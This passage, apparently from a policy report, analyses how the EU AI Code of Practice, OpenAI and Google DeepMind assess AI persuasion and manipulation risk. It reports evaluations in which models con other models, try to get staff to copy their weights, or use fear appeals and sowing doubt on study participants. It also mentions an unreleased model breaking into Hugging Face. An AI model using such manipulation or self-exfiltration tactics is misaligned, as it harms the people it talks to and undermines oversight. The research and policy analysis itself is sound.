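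The company then estimates the probability and severity of harm, either in numbers or with a rating such as "moderate". It compares the results with its tiers, which it must define by what the model can do. For instance, a model might reach the top tier if it changes people's opinions in a ten-minute conversation significantly more than a trained human canvasser does. This can be measured, but a model with the same result could do more harm in a product with a billion users than in one with ten thousand. The Code allows companies to add other measures to their tiers, such as estimates of risk, but does not require it. Leaving these measures optional seems to be a mistake for a risk that grows with reach.

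If the model reaches a tier, the company needs safeguards that hold up against people trying to get around them. It could train the model to refuse requests for covert political messaging, monitor for accounts that run thousands of near-identical conversations, or give the voice feature only to vetted customers at first. Refusal training is the least precise, because a legitimate campaign volunteer and a covert operator may type much the same request.

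All of this goes into the Model Report, which the company sends to the AI Office. In it, the company must justify its decision to release the chatbot and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also compare the risk with and without safeguards and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can read some of the conversations. After release, the company monitors how people use the chatbot and gives independent researchers free access to it, including a version with minimal safeguards. The exemption for similarly safe models also removes the duty to provide this access.

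The company still makes most of the choices that determine the result. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that companies' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. This problem is likely to be worse for manipulation testing, because the Code does not set a baseline.

### Who signed

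By August 2025, the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which objected to the Code's copyright rules, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which lists harmful manipulation as a risk. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

A company that refuses to sign the Code still has to deal with the question of manipulation, and GovAI notes that the Commission will draw on the Code when it judges whatever alternative the company adopts. In the December draft, the AI Office had suggested that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines, because systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every provider. As things stand, a company outside the Code can argue that manipulation is not a systemic risk of its model, but it has to convince officials who are used to seeing manipulation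 assessed.

### What the Commission has done

The Commission began preparing to check manipulation assessments before the Code was final. In May 2025 it opened a €9 million tender for technical help with systemic risks, as reported in MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Harmful manipulation had its own lot, with a budget of €1.2 million, compared with €1.8 million for loss of control. Under the tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the contractors for each risk are to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds, and to build evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission. The nonprofit FAR.AI will do red-teaming on the manipulation lot as a subcontractor, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

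These contracts could correct the Code's main weakness, which is that each company sets its own tiers. Officials with their own thresholds will be able to tell when a tier is too generous. Companies will also find it harder to train their models to pass private tests. But researchers and the public will not be able to judge whether the Commission's thresholds are any better.

In March 2026, a taskforce of signatories that the Commission runs discussed how to write realistic manipulation scenarios to guide testing. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a short account from a civil society project, lists scenarios for chatbots, apps and widely distributed AI-generated content. The participants left the details for later work. This discussion appears to be the closest the Commission has come to official guidance on manipulation, eight months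 after the final text and five months before it could enforce anything. At the taskforce's next meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could support the companies' assessments, as CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports. Such information matters more for manipulation than for most risks, because laboratory trials cannot show how a campaign would fare among real voters.

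The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, OpenAI explained how its work matched the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). On 24 August, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in Europe, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready, after a period of very cooperative supervision. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about the general duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate such risks, of which manipulation is one part.

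The Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The chairs had asked for a whistleblower channel when they finished the Code. This channel may be especially useful for manipulation, because an employee would know if the company had skipped a trial with human participants or chosen an easy baseline, and neither would be obvious from the published summary.

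The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, is the most detailed official reading of the Code since then. It explains how providers should divide responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. For manipulation risk, this means that someone at each company should answer for it and someone else should check that person's work.

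The AI Office's staffing may matter as much as its guidance. The chairs drafted the chapter on the assumption that it would apply to between five and fifteen companies. They warned that the Act's computing threshold, 10^25 operations, could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and they wanted the Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. If reports increase faster than the staff who read them, officials will have to choose which of the four risks to examine closely, and they could easily put off manipulation, which has the vaguest thresholds and the fewest established tests.

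## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: why persuasion was removed in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of catastrophic risks, which had included it from the start. OpenAI explained the change in one paragraph and did not say which of its criteria persuasion had failed to meet. That summer, it signed the EU Code, which committed it to assessing its models for harmful manipulation.

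### Four levels of persuasion

OpenAI published the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023. It listed four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; model autonomy; and persuasion. The persuasion category included deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information. OpenAI described the list as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision. A capability could therefore be listed because catastrophes were likely to involve it, even if it did no great damage alone.

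OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that AI would probably become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*.

OpenAI graded each category from Low to Critical. For persuasion, the grade depended on what kind of human persuasion a model could mass-produce. Strong persuasion, such as a one-to-one conversation with a campaigner or a highly polished podcast, is normally scarce because it takes effort. A model that can match it could produce as much as anyone wants at almost no cost.

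| Level | What the model's content can do | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact |
| Medium | Persuade about as well as typical human content, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a talk with a random person | It resembles hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
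| High | Show "empirically comparable persuasive effectiveness to a country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Persuade well enough "to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that is "against their natural interest" | Its persuasive power would be superhuman, and someone could use it to control governments, obtain secrets or subvert democracy |

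The step from Medium to High is very large. OpenAI did not explain who counts as a country-wide change agent, but the phrase suggests a national leader or the head of a mass movement. A model could be more persuasive than a trained canvasser or a good advertising agency and still be closer to Medium than to High.

OpenAI planned to score each model twice, once in a worst-case version without safeguards and once with them. It would not release a model that still scored High with safeguards, or continue developing one that still scored Critical. As an example, it described a model that scores High on persuasion. The testing staff report the score and their evidence, and the chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts it. OpenAI then holds back the release and tightens security, because foreign disinformation groups would probably want to steal the model. It releases the model only when further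 tests show that the safeguards have brought the score down to Medium, and it has a qualified outside auditor confirm this if it can find one.

OpenAI did not say what those safeguards would be. In a mock scorecard, it imagined reducing a model's persuasiveness from that of an op-ed to that of a low-quality article. That would make the model less useful to people who want help writing a good argument. A company can teach a model to refuse to give instructions for making a pathogen without making it much worse at anything else, but persuasion is harder to separate from the model's ordinary abilities.

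### What OpenAI tested

In the mock scorecard, OpenAI also proposed measuring whether a model's messages could get people to donate to charity, install a browser extension or type their password into a phishing site, and whether a "digital friend" could shift someone's political beliefs over a long series of conversations. Several tests targeted insiders. In one, a biology laboratory would review subtly dangerous research proposals written by a model. In another, the model would try to persuade OpenAI employees to copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new location.

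The tests in OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, were mostly simpler. The *GPT-4o System Card*, from August 2024, rated persuasion borderline Medium and the other three categories Low. OpenAI had compared the model's political articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. Overall the model was no more persuasive than the professionals, but it beat them in three of twelve comparisons, which was enough to put its text above the Medium threshold.

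OpenAI also tested GPT-4o's voice on more than 3,800 people in American states without a competitive Senate race. The model's audio clips shifted opinion 78% as much as human-made clips did, and its spoken conversations shifted opinion 65% as much as conversations with a person. Little of the effect remained when OpenAI surveyed the participants again a week later. This was probably the most realistic persuasion trial OpenAI published under the first framework, because it measured opinions before and after and checked whether the change lasted.

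OpenAI tested its next models with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. It collected replies that people had written there, had its models reply to the same kind of post, and asked human evaluators to rate how persuasive each reply was. It then calculated how often a model's reply beat a randomly chosen human one. GPT-4o and three reasoning models, o1-preview, o1-mini and o1, scored at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of humans. None passed the 95th percentile, above which OpenAI would have considered a model clearly superhuman. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT in 2022, had scored at the 38th percentile. In another test, OpenAI showed people political messages from different models and asked which was more persuasive.

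Two further tests set one model against another. In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist and tries to persuade a second model to give it some of an imaginary $100. In MakeMeSay, a model has to get its partner to say a secret codeword without arousing suspicion, and it loses if the partner guesses the word. OpenAI found that the o1 models did about 20% better than GPT-4o at MakeMeSay. In the system card for its later model GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) reported that the model had developed a strategy in MakeMePay of asking for only two or three dollars, which got it more donations but smaller ones.

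OpenAI's persuasion ratings barely changed while it ran these tests. It rated o1 Medium (OpenAI, 2024) and gave the same rating to o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and the research agent it released in February 2025. No OpenAI model was rated High on persuasion, so the category never triggered the rule against releasing such models.

### What the tests could not show

In the ChangeMyView test, evaluators rated how persuasive arguments were. The evaluators had not posted the opinions themselves, so their ratings do not show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind, let alone how anyone voted or spent money.

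A percentile also doesn't show the size of an advantage. Suppose evaluators use a five-point scale, and human replies average 3.0 while a model's average 3.7. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the model's reply beats a human's about 84% of the time, which puts the model at the 84th percentile. It would reach the same percentile with an average of only 3.14 if the standard deviation were 0.1, though hardly any reader would notice a 0.14-point difference.

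The comparison group was an even bigger problem. People who argue on Reddit in their spare time are not country-wide change agents, so no score against them could show how close a model was to the High threshold. A model that beat 99% of forum replies might still be far less persuasive than a skilled politician. OpenAI's 95th-percentile cut-off was a sensible warning level, but it didn't measure what the company had said it was worried about.

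The two games have a different limitation, because the victim is a model. Language models are trained to be helpful and tend to go along with requests, and nobody knows how closely their gullibility matches people's. The money was also imaginary, so the model playing the con artist risked far less than someone trying to steal a person's savings. Still, the games came closer than ChangeMyView to testing manipulation, since a model could win only by concealing its purpose or making up a story.

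None of these tests measured reach either. OpenAI had defined the category by what a model makes easy, but the damage would depend on how many people the model talked to, for how long and on whose behalf. A pre-release test of one reply is weak evidence of the effects of a chatbot that remembers its users and talks to millions of them each day.

OpenAI's testing was also becoming harder to keep up. The *o3-mini System Card* reports that OpenAI ran its two persuasion evaluations with human participants on a near-final version of the model and judged that the results still held for the version it launched. This was reasonable because the two versions differed only slightly, but it shows why a company that releases models every few weeks would prefer tests that need no human volunteers.

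### Version 2 and its five criteria

In an update on its voluntary commitments in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it was working on a revised framework with refined risk thresholds. The new version followed on 15 April. It replaced the old reasoning about tripwires with an explicit test. For OpenAI to track a capability, the capability must now create a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

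1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a chain of causes by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** A plausible threat model would reach OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using the tools of about 2021.
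5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it from following.

In 2023 OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, or severe harm or death to "many individuals". Version 2 replaced "many" with "thousands". Persuasion had been on the list for sixteen months under almost the same definition, so a higher severity threshold cannot be the main reason OpenAI removed it.

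The larger change was in how OpenAI applied the threshold. The original list named capabilities that a catastrophe might depend on, so persuasion could qualify as a step toward some other disaster. The new criteria require a specific path from the capability to the deaths or losses, and a test that follows that path closely. Biological weapons fit these criteria much better than persuasion, where the damage would depend on what millions of people did afterward.

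The fifth criterion, which excludes harms that both build up slowly and can still be repaired by society, was new to the framework. OpenAI notes that a Meta framework partly informed its criteria. Persuasion can meet the fourth criterion more easily than it might seem, because OpenAI counts a large enough change in scale or cost as new. Propagandists could hire troll farms long before 2021, but they could not have had a fluent writer for every voter at almost no cost.

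OpenAI also removed the Low and Medium levels, saying they had played no practical part in its work. This mattered more for persuasion than for most categories because its ratings had moved only between Low and Medium. Even if OpenAI had kept persuasion on the list, readers would have learned only that a model was below High.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI gave specific reasons for most of its other changes. It made AI self-improvement a category of its own because the risk was plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. It demoted autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and gathers resources, because OpenAI's account of how this would cause harm was not yet mature. It demoted nuclear risks partly because studying them fully requires access to classified information.

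OpenAI wrote only that the framework covers risks "meeting a specific definition of severe harms" and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". This could mean that persuasion is not severe enough, or that it fails one or more of the other four criteria. If OpenAI thinks persuasion could never cause harm on that scale, it has changed its mind about the dangers it described in 2023. But if the problem is that nobody can measure persuasion well enough, those dangers remain a reason for concern.

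OpenAI also argued that many of the problems around AI persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". This is probably true of propaganda, since a single developer cannot control what people read on social networks. But none of the five criteria concerns who can fix a problem. OpenAI still tracks biological weapons, even though governments also have to prepare for pandemics.

OpenAI also left persuasion out of its Research Categories, and that decision needs its own explanation. Those categories are meant for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm, including some that nobody can yet measure rigorously. Persuasion appears to fit that description well. Omitting it implied either that persuasion could not contribute to severe harm or that it was not a priority for preparatory work, but OpenAI did not argue for either position.

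Part of the old persuasion category survived under other names. OpenAI now studies social engineering as part of long-range autonomy, because a model carrying out a cyberattack might have to trick someone. It studies deception as a way for models to undermine their safeguards. It dropped the part about persuading the public, along with the tests of whether ordinary people would give up money or change their politics.

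### Where the risk went

Most of the measures OpenAI relies on instead were already in place. In the Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, OpenAI forbids using its products to manipulate political views. It also bans their use for political campaigning and lobbying. The company continues to investigate misuse, and it promised to keep studying how persuasive its models are and how they affect users emotionally.

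The Model Spec is the only one of these that governs what a model does in an ordinary conversation. But it describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and they can fall short. When OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency, it acknowledged that current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A release threshold would at least have required OpenAI to show that a highly persuasive model was safe enough before releasing it.

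The ban on campaigning depends on OpenAI finding out who its customers are and what they are doing. An open campaign that wants to keep its account will probably comply, but a covert one will lie, and investigators will have to find it by its behaviour.

OpenAI described society's part of the solution as content provenance, or labelling media so that people can tell where it came from. It sits on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry group that writes a technical standard for such labels, and said it was supporting provenance legislation in Florida and California. Labels are useful against a faked video of a candidate but much less so against a manipulative chatbot, because its users already know they are talking to a machine and can still be manipulated.

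OpenAI applied the change immediately to o3 and o4-mini, the first models it launched under version 2. It reported that neither reached High in any of the "three Tracked Categories", which do not include persuasion. OpenAI has not tracked persuasion under the framework since April 2025, though some later press reports still list it among the tracked risks.

### The dispute over the removal

The most detailed criticism came from the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best things about the first version, because other companies' frameworks lacked it. Under the new criteria, the only technical ground he could find for excluding persuasion was that its harms are neither instantaneous nor irremediable. OpenAI has not confirmed that this was its reason.

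Mowshowitz accepts the reasoning behind that criterion, that a company has less need to prepare for a harm people can deal with after it begins. But he objects that persuasion can disable the people who would have to respond. A sufficiently persuasive model could convince its users, or even its developers, that nothing was wrong, and could persuade other AI systems too. The harm would then be impossible to undo in practice, even though people could in theory change their minds at any time. He also doubts that society could cope with a model at the old Critical level.

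This argument is good for Critical models but weaker for the models OpenAI had, which it rated Medium. Newspapers, opponents and people's stubbornness still work against a model that persuades as well as an op-ed writer. But OpenAI wrote the framework for future models. In April 2025 it kept Critical thresholds for biology and cybersecurity while saying that none of its models had reached that level in any category, so it can hardly rely on the weakness of current models to justify leaving out only persuasion.

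The underlying disagreement is probably over whether persuasion can reach the Critical level. No human can talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests, and there may be a limit to how persuasive any speaker can be. OpenAI did not make this argument, although it would have been a better defence than the one it gave.

The critics in Goldman and Kahn (2025), *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a *Fortune* report, were worried about nearer dangers. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, said that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to some individuals, such as children or people living under authoritarian governments. Her objection is to the severity bar, since a harm can ruin one person's life while falling far short of thousands of deaths. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, suspected that OpenAI was motivated by revenue,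 but he offered no evidence. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, was more cautious. He thought that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules, and noted that the persuasive power of AI in politics was "still a contested issue".

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at CDT, warned against companies lowering the priority of a risk just as their models approach it. OpenAI's results partly support her warning. Its models rose from the 38th percentile to the 80s on ChangeMyView in about two years, and their persuasion rating went from borderline with GPT-4o to firmly Medium. But the results do not show that any model was near High, and the tests could not have established that.

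One argument for removing persuasion is that safety teams have limited time. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their magnitude, and a team that spends weeks recruiting volunteers for persuasion trials has less time for pathogens and cyberattacks. An AI safety researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, and who did not work for OpenAI, found it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He pointed out that the risk is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical weapon. Persuasion also has considerable benefits. Researchers at MIT and Cornell found that talking to a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories they believed, which a strict limit on persuasiveness might have prevented.

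This defence justifies removing persuasion from the Tracked Categories, where OpenAI must test every covered model and prepare safeguards, but not leaving it out of the Research Categories, where including it would have required little beyond further research and, where feasible, published summaries of the findings. OpenAI instead promised more loosely to keep studying the subject, with no duty to report.

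OpenAI may also have given up less than the removal suggests. Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the new version's more sensible structure but found that OpenAI had not said how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A persuasion category with equally vague safeguards would have constrained the company only slightly, but it would have kept the results public, so outsiders could have seen whether the scores were rising.

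### The rewrite announced in 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the decision to two events. The company's forthcoming model Astra appeared to be approaching the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Both events concern hacking and control of the model, so neither gave OpenAI an obvious reason to reconsider persuasion.

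Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to designate Astra as Critical, and linked to the framework's April 2025 announcement. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new requirements, including safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage) and closer monitoring of models during training. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by early December 2026, so version 2 still applies and still excludes persuasion, although OpenAI has partly returned to addressing manipulation in a separate governance document.

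## Google DeepMind's framework: a threshold for harmful manipulation added in 2025

On 22 September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of severe risks. Both companies had access to the same published research, and neither has reported a model that reached the danger level it had set for persuasion or manipulation. A company representative told Axios that Google DeepMind had developed new tests for the risk, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*).

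Google DeepMind builds its Frontier Safety Framework around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. Version 1, from May 2024, did not cover manipulation. Version 2, from February 2025, included an exploratory approach to models that start to reason deceptively. Until September 2025, the company was preparing for models that might deceive their overseers but had no threshold for models that manipulate the public. This resembled the position OpenAI had adopted in April.

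### The threshold

Version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines its manipulation threshold narrowly. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through its interactions with people, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale".

Google DeepMind classes the threshold under misuse, meaning that someone uses a released or stolen model to cause harm. Unprompted manipulation by a model therefore doesn't count towards the threshold. The EU Code covers that case better. It also applies to a distortion of either beliefs or behaviour, while Google DeepMind requires both.

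The company identifies the high-stakes contexts itself and does not list them in the framework. Because the change must come through interactions with the model, the threshold excludes some familiar forms of propaganda. For example, if a troll farm posts thousands of fake news stories written by a model, the readers never interact with the model.

"Additional" means beyond what people could do without generative AI, a baseline that the Code's entry lacks. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of a thousand deaths counts as ten deaths. This measure suits manipulation quite well, because a small effect on each of many millions of people can add up to a large expected harm. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe".

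Google DeepMind labels the threshold "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially, because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. A model that reaches it must still go through the same process as one that reaches the threshold for biological weapons or cyberattack. Version 3 also called its misalignment thresholds exploratory, but Google DeepMind said that those, unlike the manipulation threshold, were for illustration only and had no criteria for deciding whether a risk was acceptable.

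### What happens if a model reaches it

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level as a warning that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, allows that plan to include moving the alert threshold if the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This may be sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but it weakens the argument that companies cannot move their own limits.

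A model that reaches the critical level needs safeguards such as safety training, monitoring, account moderation and user verification. The company must also write a safety case, which an internal governance body must accept before any general release. Development and internal use can continue in the meantime. OpenAI's 2023 framework, by contrast, would have required OpenAI to stop developing any model that still scored Critical on persuasion after safeguards.

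When Google DeepMind judges the remaining risk, it may consider what other companies have released. If a rival's model has reached the same level with weaker safeguards, releasing a new model at that level adds less risk. This reasoning is sound for each individual release, but it lets the least careful company lower the standard for the rest. That could happen with persuasion, since OpenAI's framework no longer requires it to prepare safeguards against it.

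The framework also recommends how strongly companies should protect a model's weights from theft. For manipulation, version 3 recommended level 2 on a scale developed by RAND, the same level as for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Version 3.1 raised all three to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups, for example through background checks and round-the-clock incident response. Google DeepMind says it did not go higher on manipulation because the harm would unfold more slowly than in other cases and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse.

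These reasons are very close to OpenAI's fifth criterion, that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Google DeepMind accepted much the same facts, but it first decided to track the risk and then used them to decide how much protection a manipulative model needs. This seems the better approach, because a slow harm can still be severe.

Version 3.1 did not change the wording of the manipulation threshold. Its main addition was the Tracked Capability Level, a lower threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for models that can evade oversight. It set none for manipulation, although it may add others as its research develops. Version 3.1 also introduced a proper process for deciding whether misalignment risks are acceptable, which left manipulation as the only risk with an exploratory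 threshold.

### Testing Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people

Most of the company's evidence comes from nine studies of its model Gemini 3 Pro, which Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They recruited 3,590 people in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India, and ran separate studies on public policy, finance and health in each country.

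Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that argued for one side. The rest discussed the subject with Gemini for at least five exchanges, while the model tried to persuade them of its assigned side. In one version, the researchers gave the model only this covert goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. In the other, they told it to use specific manipulative tactics. Participants then gave their view again and had a chance to act on it.

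In the policy studies, Americans discussed issues such as police use of live facial recognition, and Indians discussed farm subsidies or a national minimum wage. They could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a small real bonus on their strategy. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements and could trade their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

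The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side had switched to the promoted side by the end. The percentages follow from the counts and odds ratios that Akbulut and colleagues report.

| Subject | Read cards | Talked to the model with only a goal | Talked to the model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

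These are large differences for a short conversation, especially in finance. People's behavior changed less than their opinions. In the finance studies, 62% of people who talked to the manipulative version staked their bonus, compared with 52% of those who read cards. In the policy studies, about 40% signed the petition after talking to the manipulative version, compared with 34% of card readers. The gap in donations, 15% against 12%, was small enough to be due to chance.

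On health, surprisingly, the model given only a goal did no better than the cards. Participants found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on medical topics may have made it stick closely to its instructions. The health cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, were also unusually persuasive.

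#### How much of this was manipulation?

The researchers had another model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a goal. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing minds on policy. Most of the effect probably came from ordinary argument, or from the chance to ask questions, which people reading a card do not have. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy".

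Appeals to fear and guilt were even correlated with slightly less change, while maligning other groups and sowing doubt about people's sources of information were correlated with more. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some may be due to chance. The counts of tactics are also uncertain, because the judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones.

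Participants in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, their beliefs strengthened less, but they were more willing to sign up or pay. A company that tests only in English-speaking Western countries could therefore misjudge the risk in one of its largest markets.

The studies could not show severe harm, because causing it would be unethical. They covered text conversations on topics where most people will accept a stranger's advice, and did not cover companionship, romance or highly personalised targeting of vulnerable people. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in a laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. She writes that the company is looking for ethical ways to test discussions of deeply held personal beliefs, and plans to study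 voice, video and models that can act on their own.

### How far Gemini is from the threshold

When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google DeepMind reported in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that the model manipulated people more effectively than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more effectively than earlier models. The model had not reached the critical level for manipulation, or even the alert threshold, though it did cross the alert threshold for cybersecurity.

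The company counts only harmful outcomes toward the threshold, such as economic or physical harm or damage to democracy. It recognises that manipulation also wrongs people by interfering with their reasoning, but considers this outside the framework's scope. So the studies' figures on manipulative tactics, their closest measure of manipulation itself, do not directly affect whether a model reaches the threshold.

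The lack of improvement over earlier models slightly strengthens the case for removing manipulation from the EU Code's list, which is meant for risks specific to the most advanced models. But Google DeepMind compared successive models of its own, and a plateau between two recent models is weak evidence about a longer period.

Outsiders cannot easily follow the trend. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety page linked to only one full safety report, on Gemini 3 Pro, and directed readers to model cards for summaries.

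### Why Google DeepMind added it

Google DeepMind has said fairly little about why it added the threshold. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented it as a way to put the company's earlier research into practice, including 2024 work by El-Sayed and colleagues on how models manipulate people. King adds that models are getting better at natural conversation. Neither reason explains how manipulation could cause severe harm, but together they suggest that Google DeepMind was more willing than OpenAI to track a risk before it had a good account of the damage, provided it had a way to study the risk.

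The EU Code probably played a part as well, though Google DeepMind has not said so. Google had signed the Code by August 2025, and version 3 followed within weeks, using the Code's name for the risk. Version 3 also committed the company to reviewing whether the framework was adequate to manage "systemic risk", a term from the AI Act. By April 2026, Google DeepMind had replaced that term with "significant and severe risk".

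There is evidence against this explanation too. Google DeepMind's research on manipulation began before the Code existed, and OpenAI signed the same Code without restoring persuasion to its framework. The difference may come partly from how the companies document their legal compliance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's team, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have published separate documents to meet their legal obligations, while Google DeepMind appears not to have done so. A company that uses one document as both its safety framework and its legal compliance document has to include manipulation in it. Google DeepMind and OpenAI may therefore disagree less about the danger than their frameworks suggest.

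### Too vague, or too high?

The GovAI reviewer welcomes most of version 3.1 but thinks Google DeepMind could better justify its thresholds. The reviewer also criticises the company for not explaining how severe harm differs from significant harm, or who inside it can block a release. These criticisms are general, and the reviewer's example of the unclear line between the two kinds of harm is weapons. But they apply more strongly to manipulation, because there is no record of harm from manipulative chatbots comparable to the casualty counts from past chemical attacks. Without a figure for "severe" or a list of contexts, two careful evaluators could disagree about what the 65% in the finance studies means.

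The threshold may also be too high to be useful. A model can change the minds of most people who disagree with it about an investment and remain below even the alert threshold. Google DeepMind can reasonably reply that the funds were imaginary and the bonus was tiny, so the studies provide little evidence about whether people would risk their savings. It would also be a mistake to treat every persuasive model as a potential catastrophe. But these are reasons to add a lower tier that triggers lighter measures, which is what Tracked Capability Levels are for. The harms from manipulation that seem most likely, such as large-scale fraud or interference in a close election, could well be significant without being severe, and the framework has no threshold for them.

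## How other developers handle manipulation, and OpenAI's partial return to it in 2026

On 28 May 2026, thirteen months after it stopped tracking persuasion, OpenAI listed manipulation as a risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators and which is separate from the document that had listed persuasion. It serves as the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and as the public summary of the one OpenAI must have under the EU Code of Practice. It lists the same four risks as the Code. SB 53 does not mention manipulation, so OpenAI almost certainly included it because of the Code.

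In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new document applies the framework's relevant parts to specific legal duties. The framework contained plenty of relevant material on cyberattack and biological weapons but almost none on manipulation, because it no longer covered persuasion.

### Three sets of tiers and a gap

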